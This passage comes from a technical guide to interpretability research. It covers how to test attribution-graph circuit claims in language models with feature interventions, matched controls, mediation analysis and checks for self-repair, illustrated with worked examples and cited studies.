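Freezing the attention patterns matches the intervention to the graph, which contains only effects that pass through the original patterns. This is the right choice for testing a particular arrow, although direct effects are then nearly certain to agree with the graph. To test whether a feature matters to the output in normal operation, researchers need to let the attention patterns change, because the feature may work by changing where the model attends.

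How much freezing attention matters depends on the behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines directions that researchers add to a model's activity to control whether it refuses a request. Freezing all attention scores made this steering only 8.75% less effective across two model families, so most of the effect came from what attention heads copied rather than where they attended. But when a model has to find the right earlier word, freezing attention can remove the process that needs explaining.

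Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to this process. An attention head gives each earlier position a score based on the residual stream there and at the current position. If features describe both streams, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over pairs of (activation of current feature × activation of earlier feature × fit between them) + remaining terms

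The fit depends on the head's weights, and the remaining terms contain biases and reconstruction errors. The largest pairs show which features attracted the head's attention. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, so researchers can see which heads to investigate.

The original graph for the "Aunt Sally" text did not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to the first "Sally". The new method showed that the relevant heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Kamath's team then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the first "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. Because the feature's other effects remained intact, this intervention directly tests whether the feature guides attention.

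The experiment also showed that freezing attention can make an effect larger. The team had to change 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads began attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When the team froze the attention of the unchanged heads, changing fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect. Freezing attention can therefore hide compensation by other heads, as well as effects that depend on where the model attends.

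The method doesn't yet fully explain attention. A head turns its scores into weights that sum to one, so a high score at one position doesn't explain why other positions received little weight. Kamath and colleagues still have to search for important inhibitory effects by hand. They also use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the original prompt.

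It is often simplest to run an intervention both ways. If the two results agree, changes in attention probably make little net difference on that prompt. If they differ, the graph leaves out something that affects the result.

### What a report should state

Another researcher can repeat an intervention and judge what it tests only if the report gives these settings:

- the model and the transcoder, and whether the change was made in the original or the replacement model
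- each feature's layer and index, the token positions, and whether the change continued while the model generated more text
- the original and new activations, including the source of any average or contrasting value
- every strength tested, with the results for each
- the members of each supernode and when the researcher chose them
- the patching method, the layer range and how the researcher selected it
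- whether attention and normalisation could respond
- the change in the logits of the answer and its main competitors, and in features inside and outside the proposed circuit

A report of the intervention on P could take two lines: "We changed P's activation from 10 to 0 at the last token of the prompt, using constrained patching over layers 1 and 2 (chosen from the graph) with attention and normalisation frozen. R rose from 4 to 6 and L stayed at 6."

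## Comparing the effect with control features, and interpreting no effect

If inhibiting a feature lowers the logit of the model's answer by 0.5, the feature may play its claimed role in the circuit. But any disturbance of the same size in that layer might also lower the logit by about 0.5. To distinguish these explanations, researchers make an equivalent change to control features outside the circuit and compare the effects.

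### What to match

Control features should share every property that could produce the effect without the proposed role.

| Property to match | What could otherwise explain the effect |
|---|---|
| Number of features | Removing more features does more damage |
| Layers and token positions | Late features, and features at the last token, act on the answer more directly |
| Activation | Removing a strongly active feature takes more out of the model |
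| Influence | Features with strong paths to the output matter whatever they represent |
| Size of the edit | Any change of that size disturbs the model |

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looks for features that a model uses to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In one test, removing nine such features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average, so losing nine features this active does not by itself explain the drop. However, the controls were not matched on influence, so removing nine other equally influential features might have done as much damage.

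The size of an edit is the change in activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector. If two features have decoder vectors of length 1 and activations of 4 and 1, removing them separately makes changes of length 4 and 1. For a group of features, researchers need the length of the combined change. Two changes of length 3 combine to a length of 6 if they point the same way, about 4.2 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite.

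A random direction of the same length is a weaker control than a real feature because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, random directions may fall into relatively inactive dimensions of the model.

Researchers can also match the size of the effect on the whole output and then test whether the proposed features affect the target more than control features do. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), researchers weakened an intervention on a selected group of features until its KL divergence matched that of a random group of six. They succeeded on 25 of 34 inputs. The mean KL divergence was about 0.0011 for both groups, but the selected group moved the target logit by 0.730 and the random group by 0.098. The selected group therefore had a more specific effect, at least at this low strength. The test used only one random group, and neither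 intervention was strong enough to switch the model to the target answer.

The number of control sets limits how surprising a result can be. If the proposed features were no different from the controls, they would have the largest effect one time in 20 with 19 control sets, and one time in four with three. If a researcher picks the layer range or strength at which the proposed features have their largest effect, the researcher should do the same for each control set.

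The best control depends on the claim. Random features from the same layers are enough to show that a graph finds features that matter. If the claim is that the features matter because they represent Texas, the controls should have similar influence but represent something else.

### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026) used both kinds of control in the June 2026 revision of *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features.

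They first sorted the features in each graph into supernodes automatically. A language model wrote four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and fixed rules grouped the features by the words they were most active on. The graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" had 1,182 features, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)".

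They then tried to swap one entity for another. For example, to change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, they would suppress the features grouped under Dallas, Texas and Austin and amplify the corresponding features from a Californian city's graph. By default, they multiplied the original entity's features by −2 and the new entity's by 20. If that failed, they searched for a better amplification strength. They let attention change during the swap, and counted the swap as successful if the new answer, or a recognisable part of it, appeared in the model's continuation.

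The researchers compared three sets of features for each pair of entities:

- *Concept-labelled groups* came from the automatic sorting.
- *Matched random features* had the same number of features in each layer but came from outside all the concept groups.
- *Influence-matched top features* were the highest-ranked features in each graph, taken in order until their total influence reached that of the labelled features.

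| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | Matched random | Influence-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups redirected the answer far more often than either control in the first three domains. The evidence for painters is weak. The comparison with influence-matched features covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, where the labelled groups succeeded in 16.1%, against 7.1% for the controls. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). For founders, the paper lists 132 pairs in this comparison, but its success counts fit a total of 90 pairs. That would explain why the labelled groups score 50.0% there and 41.7% in the main results.

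The 0.7% figure for random features may be too low. Elsewhere, the paper reports 4.6% for single random sets at the default strength, and the best of three sets can't succeed less often than the average set. The two figures probably come from different scoring rules. Even if the three sets never succeeded on the same pair, their 4.6% rates would add up to only about 14%, so the gap would remain large.

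A more serious problem is that Birardi and Paulo made more attempts with the labelled groups than with the controls. Each swap involved features for the input (Dallas), the intermediate step (Texas) and the answer (Austin). They tried all seven combinations of these groups and counted the best result. They made three attempts with random features and one with influence-matched features, although they searched for the best strength in all three conditions.

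When the labelled groups included all three kinds of features, they succeeded in 43.1% of pairs for states, 15.6% for books, 25.8% for founders and 11.1% for painters. The advantage over influence-matched features was still large for states and founders, but much smaller for books and painters. Most of the success with books came from leaving out the features for the character named in the prompt. At the default strength, amplifying the book and author features succeeded in 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character features reduced this to 5.6%.

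In another experiment, a flaw in the control inflated its success rates. As a control, Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the answers for 49 states to Austin by amplifying only the most influential features in the Dallas graph. In an early version, using the top 21, 100 and 200 features worked for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, which made ranking by influence look about as good as labelling. But these features had inherited the group names, so the researchers could choose the best of seven named combinations. When they amplified each set as a whole, the success rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

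The corrected control still doesn't isolate the value of the labels, because it reduced the number of attempts from seven to one. Testing seven random subsets of the same top features, with the same sizes as the labelled subsets, would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the number of attempts.

A human-labelled graph for Dallas gives clearer evidence that the choice of features matters more than their total influence. With groups from that graph, the swap succeeded for 38 of the 49 states and amplified only four features on average. With the top 21 features, it succeeded for three states, even though those features had about five times as much influence.

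### Suppressing an answer is weaker evidence

Birardi and Paulo also counted how often the original answer disappeared, using the default strengths and all three kinds of features.

| Domain | Labelled groups | Matched random |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| First names of painters | 37.8% | 74.4% |

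Random features suppressed the original answer more often than labelled ones in three of the four domains. This may be because amplifying dozens of unrelated features by up to 20 times disrupts the output in general. In 30 measurements on US states, no swap succeeded when the KL divergence was 12 or more. Birardi and Paulo instead suggest that suppression only requires changing enough of the features behind the original answer, whereas redirection requires features that represent the new one. Their explanation seems less likely because the random features came from outside the concept groups, so they should have missed most of the features behind the original answer.

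If an answer disappears when researchers inhibit a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence for a circuit, especially if the change was large. It is stronger evidence if the answer switches to a particular alternative that the claim predicted, because that is less likely to happen by accident. If the claim doesn't predict an alternative, researchers can make the same change on other prompts to see whether it damages those answers too.

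*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looks for features that detect ungrammatical sentences and sets three criteria for them. Removing the features should make ungrammatical sentences more likely, leave grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. A general loss of fluency would not meet these criteria. The researchers also remove an equal number of random features for comparison.

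Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested whether removing groups of features in Gemma 2 2B affected only the related task. Removing groups related to country facts left accuracy at 100% on verb tasks and 93% on translation. But removing groups related to verbs reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three kinds of task. Testing only on verb tasks would have made these features look specific to verbs.

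### Why the swaps do not refute the influence score

The most influential features were poor at redirecting answers. The influence score estimates how much a feature contributes to the answer the model already gives, not how well it can redirect the model to another. In the three-feature example, Q has an influence of 0.5 because it supports L through R. Amplifying Q doesn't promote a different answer unless Q also has a path to that answer.

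On real prompts, much of the influence comes from features that support many possible answers. Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland and found 119 features that had the same role in both and carried about half of the total influence in each. Features that prepare the model to name a capital may be essential to "Austin", but they support "Sacramento" just as well. Removing them could have the large effect their influence predicts without favouring either city.

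The swaps also can't test whether influence predicts effect size, because the researchers gave the labelled and control features the same total influence. Differences in total influence therefore can't explain the difference in success. A proper test would remove features with different influence scores and measure how much the output changes, as Anthropic's team did. The swap results are a reason not to rely on influence alone when choosing features to produce a new answer.

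### When several features carry the same information

An intervention may have no noticeable effect because other features carry the same information.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested features in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 9 at the last token and found features that respond to a particular name when it is the correct answer. Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference between the correct name and the other name by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the feature's name was correct, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

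Munigety then removed fifteen of these features together. The average logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered correctly on 98.4% of prompts. He concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the answer.

The result is weaker evidence for redundancy than it appears, because each feature matters mainly for its own name. Most of the fifteen were irrelevant to any given prompt, so the experiment did not remove fifteen features that all supported the same answer. Accuracy was also an insensitive measure. With a logit difference of 3.71 and a loss of 0.67 per feature, the model would have to lose about six relevant features before its answer changed. Accuracy was 98.4% after removing one feature and stayed there after removing more, while the logit difference declined more clearly.

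These were also features of a small autoencoder at one layer, not nodes in an attribution graph. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variation in the model's activity there, compared with 99.7% for the full autoencoder.

To test for redundancy on one prompt, a researcher can remove all the features, across layers, that seem to support the same answer and compare the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. If the joint effect is much larger, the features can partly replace one another. If removing all of them also has no effect, redundancy within that group can't explain why removing a single feature had none.

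*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an extreme example from a model with specially designed logical units. One unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words, but removing its output hardly changed the model's predictions. The researchers then removed the direction representing this distinction from the layer's whole output. This increased the model's loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length, so the distinction mattered even though no single unit was necessary for it.

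### When other components compensate

In self-repair, other components change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for what is missing. R does this in the three-feature example, because removing P releases R from inhibition and leaves L at 6.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied self-repair on the same naming task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output and eight that serve as backups. Removing the three main heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

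To find the backups, Gong's team measured how much more each head mattered once the main heads were gone:

growth = effect of removing the candidate after the main heads − effect of removing it alone

The same idea applies to features. Removing R alone lowers L by 4. If P is already missing, removing R lowers L by 6, from 6 to 0. R's growth is therefore 2, the amount by which it compensated for P. Q's growth is also 2, because Q supports L through R. So a feature with a high growth score is on a route that compensates, but it is not necessarily the component that changed.

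Gong and colleagues measured the change in the whole output distribution instead of a single logit. Ranking heads by growth placed a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that no score based on a component's activation, its slope and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A low influence score therefore doesn't rule out a backup.

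As an unusually strict control, they took 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage to the task, size of the change in the output, and depth in the model. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, the ranking placed a backup head above another head only about 40% of the time, worse than guessing. This suggests the method had found heads that compensate for the three main heads in particular, not heads that respond to any similar damage.

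Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair is already present before the ablation. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Many other neurons, which they call counterweights, opposed these main neurons in proportion to the main neurons' signal. Weakening the main neurons therefore weakened the opposition too, which looked like repair.

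The team described each downstream component's contribution with a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the main signal

The researchers set the strength to 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no difference between true and false, and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. The slope of contribution against strength was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components. Of these, 52 were counterweights, meaning their slope was negative. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths not used in the fit.

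R behaves in the same way. Its contribution to L is 6 − 0.2 × P's activation, as long as R remains active. The contribution is 4 at P's normal activation of 10, and 6 without P. The same formula applies when a researcher removes P, and the negative edge from P to R already shows that R's activation will rise.

Some compensation may work differently. The straight-line rule held for only seven of the ten heads that Ahmad's team could test on the naming task. An inactive feature may also not respond until a change takes it over its threshold. Testing a removal at only one strength can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one. Researchers should therefore look for negative edges from the removed feature, test several strengths, and then remove or hold fixed the components that appear to compensate.

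### When the group is too small or the change too weak

In the acronym circuit, inhibiting "say _A" at −1 has a weak effect, but this does not count against the graph. The group has a single feature, which acts mainly through the "say DA_" group, so anyone using the graph to predict the effect before the test would have expected a small one.

The clear effect at −5 needs a control more than the weak effect at −1 does, because it comes from a larger change. Multiplying an activation by −5 changes it by six times its natural value, compared with twice for −1. To test whether the effect is specific to "say _A", a researcher could make equally large changes to other features in the same layers.

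Amplifying a few features more strongly doesn't always make up for leaving others out. In one set of swaps, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name the founder of Facebook. Amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features failed at every strength from 20 to 200, but amplifying all 67 features sometimes succeeded. With only the top feature amplified, the model continued to write about the founder of Alibaba.

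Deng and colleagues compared groups of features that are active together with the single feature whose removal changed the output most. On questions about countries, they tried to change the country, the kind of fact, or both.

| Change | Whole group | Single strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Kind of fact | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Intervening on a single feature was often enough to produce an effect, but not always. After a null result, it is therefore better to add similar features to the intervention before increasing its strength.

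### When error nodes carry the signal

A transcoder's error nodes may contain part of the information that a researcher is trying to remove. Changing the features leaves this part in place, so the model may still give the same answer. This is more likely if the graph shows that error nodes supply much of the input to the next features in the circuit.

To test this, a researcher can take a similar prompt with a different answer and record the MLP outputs at the same layers and positions. Three replacements on the original prompt then show where the information is:

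- the part of the MLP output that the transcoder features reproduce
- the error only
- the whole MLP output

If replacing the features doesn't change the answer, but replacing the error or the whole output does, the features leave out something important. If replacing the whole output doesn't change the answer either, the MLPs at those positions probably don't carry the difference between the prompts. The signal may then be in attention, at other positions or in other layers.

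### When inactive features respond

The influence score ignores features that are inactive on the prompt, but an intervention may switch them on. Ameisen and colleagues mention that such features could correct for a perturbation and dampen its effect. To check for this, a researcher can record the features that become active after the intervention, then repeat the intervention while holding those features at zero. If the effect now appears, those features were compensating for the intervention.

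*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a way to predict these changes for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Predictions were far better when the researchers estimated every feature's new score and chose the active features again. However, in a test on the model itself, these more accurate feature values were worse at predicting the model's behaviour. A list of newly active features therefore suggests what to test but doesn't show which of them affect the answer.

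Some circuit claims are about a feature being inactive, as with the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so the null result is not evidence for or against the claim. A better test is to activate the feature or remove whatever suppresses it. Ameisen's team found candidate features by pairing prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

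### When a null result counts against the circuit

A null result is informative only if the claim predicted a different result. Suppose the local replacement model predicts that removing a group of features will lower a logit by 2. In the original model, removing the group lowers the logit by 0.1, and removing each of 19 matched control groups lowers it by between 0 and 0.3. That is strong evidence against the predicted effect. If the predicted fall had been 0.1, the same measurement would have agreed with the graph.

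The result should count against the claim that the features matter to the output when these conditions also hold:

- The researcher used the prompt from which the graph came and measured logits, not just whether the answer changed.
- The same procedure changes the answer when applied to a feature already known to affect it.
- The intervention covered the whole group, at several strengths, with attention both frozen and free.
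- Removing likely backups together with the group had no more effect than removing matched controls.
- Error nodes and newly active features don't explain the missing effect.

The original prompt matters because a feature can remain active on a paraphrase but lose its effect. When Munigety reworded his sentences, the name features' activations fell by only 10 to 20%, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The effect of removing the feature that responds to "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08 logits. Finding no effect on the new wording would count against a general claim about how the model chooses names, but not against a claim about the original sentence.

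If removing the backups reveals the expected effect, the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. Ameisen and colleagues argue that mechanisms can be important without being strictly necessary, because several often work in parallel. Researchers should then include the backups in the circuit, or claim only that the named features contribute. If the tests find no backups, it isn't enough to suppose that some exist, because any null result for any circuit could be explained that way.

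Some circuit claims imply that an intervention will have little or no effect. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and its graph has two parallel routes, one from "Michael Jordan" and one from "sport". Inhibiting the features on either route greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the features on the other route, as the graph predicted. Assuming that each route's features were active on its own words, only inhibiting the "Michael Jordan" features tested this prediction. The model passes information only forwards through a text, so inhibiting the "sport" features could not have affected features on the earlier name even if the graph were wrong.

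## Testing the path and not only the feature

Matched controls can show that a feature affects the answer more than similar features do. But a circuit claim is also about the path from the feature to the answer, and a change in the answer alone is little evidence about that path.

### From one feature to a whole circuit

Researchers often support a circuit with an argument of this form:

1. If A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of X, then inhibiting A will lower that logit.
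2. Inhibiting A lowered it.
3. Therefore A acts on X through B and C.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because other circuits that contain A predict the same fall. The argument also needs the premise that no other plausible circuit predicts this result, and intervening on A alone rarely supports that premise.

Showing that changing A changes X leaves many possible diagrams of how they are connected. If effects run only forwards in the order A, B, C, X, there are six possible arrows and therefore 64 possible diagrams. Of these, 47 contain a route from A to X, and unless routes cancel, changing A will change X in all 47. Each further result rules out more of them.

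| Result of changing A | Diagrams that still fit |
|---|---|
| X changes | 47 |
| B and C change as well | 21 |
| With B held fixed, neither C nor X changes | 3 |
| With C held fixed instead, X does not change | 1 |

Only the chain from A through B and C to X passes all four tests. The count excludes features outside the diagram, so an arrow from A to X could stand for a route through them.

### Direct and knock-on effects

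The change in B is the weakest evidence among these results, because frozen attention makes it nearly certain. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the change is guaranteed if the patched layers extend to the one where the model calculates B, because no MLP between A and B can then respond. In the earlier example, A has an activation of 4, its edge to B has a weight of 2, and B's input is 5. Multiplying A by −1 lowers B's input by twice the edge weight, from 5 to 1, which a researcher could have calculated from the graph without running the model.

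The same limit applies to the 36,000 interventions by Der and colleagues, each of which tested a single arrow and stopped at its target.

A knock-on effect is a real test because the original model has to produce it:

1. The change to A alters the residual stream at B's layer.
2. The original MLP in that layer calculates a new output from the altered stream.
3. If B describes part of what this MLP does, the output changes along B's decoder vector, in proportion to the change in B.
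4. That change reaches C, and the MLP in C's layer has to respond in the same way.

B's activation comes from the transcoder's encoder, so it can fall even if the MLP does nothing that corresponds to B. In that case, the fall in B has no effect later in the original model. To test whether it has an effect, researchers have to end the patched range before B's layer, or the patch will overwrite the MLP's response.

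### Holding the intermediate feature fixed

C may also fall because A acts on it directly. Researchers can separate the routes with mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that bypasses it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. For a single intermediate feature, the full analysis takes four runs. In the three-feature example, R is the intermediate feature and L is the output.

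| Run | L when testing Q | L when testing P |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 6 | 6 |
| Feature removed, R free to respond | 2 | 6 |
| Feature removed, R held at 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Feature intact, R set to its value from the second run | 2 | 8 |

Removing Q lowers L by 4, but has no effect if R stays at its original value. All of Q's effect therefore passes through R. The last run is consistent with this, because changing R alone also lowers L by 4. P has no effect in the second run, but the other two runs show that it adds 2 to L directly and lowers L by 2 through R.

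A researcher can also run the test in reverse by removing Q first and then restoring R. Removing Q lowers L to 2, and restoring R brings it back to 6. This ends in the same state as removing Q while holding R fixed, so it adds no independent evidence for the path. However, restoring R measures how much of the lost logit R can recover, while holding R fixed measures how much of Q's effect survives without R's response.

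The fourth run does add evidence when the effects of the two routes aren't additive. Suppose A acts on X directly and through B, and removing A switches B off. X is either 1 or 0. The table compares a model in which either route is enough to produce X with one in which both are necessary.

| Run | Either route is enough | Both routes are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 1 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 0 |
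| A removed, B held fixed | 1 | 0 |
| A intact, B switched off | 1 | 0 |

If either route is enough to produce X, holding B fixed removes A's effect, just as holding R fixed removed Q's. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that A acts only through B, although the direct route can produce X by itself. If both routes are necessary, holding B fixed leaves A's effect intact, which suggests that B plays no part, but X disappears when B alone is switched off.

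Vaidyanathan's team calls the discrepancy between the two estimates an interaction:

interaction = output with nothing changed − output with A removed and B held − output with only B changed + output with A removed

The interaction is −1 when either route is enough, +1 when both are necessary, and 0 for P and Q. The paper proves that it is zero if the later layers respond linearly over the range of the test. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much B and the activity that bypasses it change, and on how sharply the model's response curves. Smaller changes therefore make the two estimates more likely to agree.

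Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the disagreement for attention heads by switching between two prompts. They ranked the heads by the effect of changing each one alone, then by the effect of restoring each one alone. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.996. On the task of naming the person who receives an object, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they differed more. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Changing one head at a time underestimated the effect of backup heads, while restoring one at a time showed almost no effect for heads that work only in combination. A typical feature test involves different components and smaller changes, but these results show that the choice between the two estimates can matter a great deal.

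Holding B fixed in the original model takes some care, because B is not a separate part of that model. The researcher multiplies the change in B's activation by B's decoder vector and subtracts the result from the MLP's output. This restores only B's own contribution. If the activations of several near-duplicates of B have also fallen, those drops still affect later layers, and A will seem to bypass B. Holding the whole supernode fixed is therefore better, though part of the signal may still travel in the portion of the MLP's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

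### Basketball and addition

The Michael Jordan prompt illustrates what ordinary interventions establish about a path. Two parallel routes lead to "basketball", one from his name and one from "sport". The route from his name runs through basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Ameisen's team found that inhibiting either starting point had a large effect on the answer, and so did inhibiting the basketball features.

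These results show that each group matters, but not that "Michael Jordan" acts through the basketball features. Both groups could affect the logit separately, and the graph contains a direct edge from "Michael Jordan" to the answer. A more decisive experiment would inhibit "Michael Jordan" while holding the basketball features fixed. If the graph is right, the logit should still fall, but by less than when those features are free to change.

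The evidence about the path is better for 36 + 59. The graph has one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number weakened three later groups of features: those for adding 6 and 9, for a sum ending in 5, and for a sum ending in 95. The approximate-size routes stayed mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for the approximate size of either number produced the opposite pattern. General damage to the model would probably have weakened both kinds of route, so each kind served as a control for the other.

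The new answers are less convincing. One of them, 98, fitted the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, but the other was 91, where the idea predicts 92. If both last digits had been random, at least one would have matched about one time in five. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology skeptically. The two answers do not undermine the evidence for separate routes, but they leave open how the model chooses a new digit when one route fails.

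Part of the addition path also has mathematical support. If a feature reads two digits directly, its input is the sum of one contribution from each digit. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No such feature can respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to no others, so the model needs an intermediate step that combines particular digits. Some feature like "6 plus 9" must exist, but it takes an intervention to show that the one in the graph performs this step.

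### Planning a word in advance

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes closest to testing a path, because its definition of planning requires one. A model plans only if an internal representation of a word or concept meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
- *Backward planning:* it also causes the model to write preceding words that suit it.

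A model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" and later output it because of that representation. This is forward planning. It is also backward planning if the representation helped cause the model to output "is". Predicting a future word from a model's activity doesn't show that the activity caused either word. In one check, probes predicted which animal some models would mention in a story, but replacing the relevant activity with activity from another prompt produced the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

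To test both conditions, the researchers gave five Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions that call for "a" or "an" followed by a particular noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs, features for a planned word such as "accountant" excite features for saying "an", and these raise the logit of "an".

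Removing the planning features made "an" less likely where a model had answered correctly, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because models choose the more common article by default. As a control, the researchers changed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Removing these occasionally did harm, but amplifying them didn't help.

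The results so far would fit equally well with a simpler circuit, in which the decoder vector for "accountant" happens to point partly towards "an" and raises its logit directly. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only direct effects. Removing the planning features now did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through later features.

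This experiment rules out the direct route as the main explanation, but it doesn't identify the intermediate features, because freezing everything blocks every indirect route at once, including any that the diagram omits. The evidence that the effect passes through the features for saying "an" comes from the graph. Holding only those features fixed would test whether it does.

An experiment in Chinese shows why the distinction matters. In Chinese, a measure word comes before a counted noun, like "head" in "ten head of cattle". When the researchers swapped planning features between ten sentences, the model produced the other sentence's measure word up to 52% of the time. This happened only about half as often when they allowed direct effects alone, so later computation evidently carried much of the effect. But many of the graphs had no feature for the specific measure word, so the transcoders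 probably failed to capture the intermediate step.

The path failed the test on rhyming couplets. The researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it changed too. This looks like backward planning, in which the new rhyme shapes the earlier words and those words lead to the rhyme. To check, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, and let the model finish each one while still steering it. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed words had not made the rhyme any easier to reach. Seeing that A changes both B and X is therefore not enough to show that A acts on X through B.

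### Why long paths are harder to predict

The longer a path is, the more predictions about it depend on the local replacement model responding to changes as the original model does. The cosine similarity between the two models' responses had already fallen to about 0.8 one layer after a change.

This corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees between the predicted and actual changes. If two changes have the same length, the squared difference between them, relative to the squared length of one, is

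2 − 2 × cosine = 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

This equals the squared error that Ameisen's team measured, so the two averages are consistent with a model that, after one layer, predicts the size of an effect about correctly but gets part of its direction wrong. Ordinary transcoders had about the same cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster over later layers.

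Suppose each layer added an independent error and its response had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct one. The similarity would fall to 0.64 after two layers, 0.51 after three and 0.33 after five. Real errors may not compound this way, but the calculation shows how small errors at each layer can make predictions inaccurate many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues describe their predictions as reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream.

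The number of layers between the intervention and the measurement is a better guide to a path's reliability than the number of edges in the path. A single edge from a cross-layer feature can span most of the model, and the original MLPs in all those layers may respond to the intervention in ways the edge doesn't capture.

The published case studies worked well, but their tests were much less demanding than predicting the whole change in the model's activity. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes, checked whether other supernodes rose or fell, and used the layer range with the largest effect. A supernode's total activation can fall as predicted even if the graph is wrong about many other features.

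For a long path, researchers can test shorter segments, for example by changing A and measuring B and C, then changing B and measuring C and D. Each prediction then covers fewer layers. But even if A affects B and B affects D, removing A may not affect D. Suppose B keeps D switched off whenever B's activation is above 2. Removing B switches D on, but removing A only lowers B from 5 to 3, so D stays off. Researchers therefore still need to test the path from end to end, even if they can predict only the direction of the result from the graph.

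### Effects through a route the model does not normally use

An intervention may produce the predicted answer by activating a route that is inactive on ordinary text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input to its output. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it and normally only the third carries the signal.

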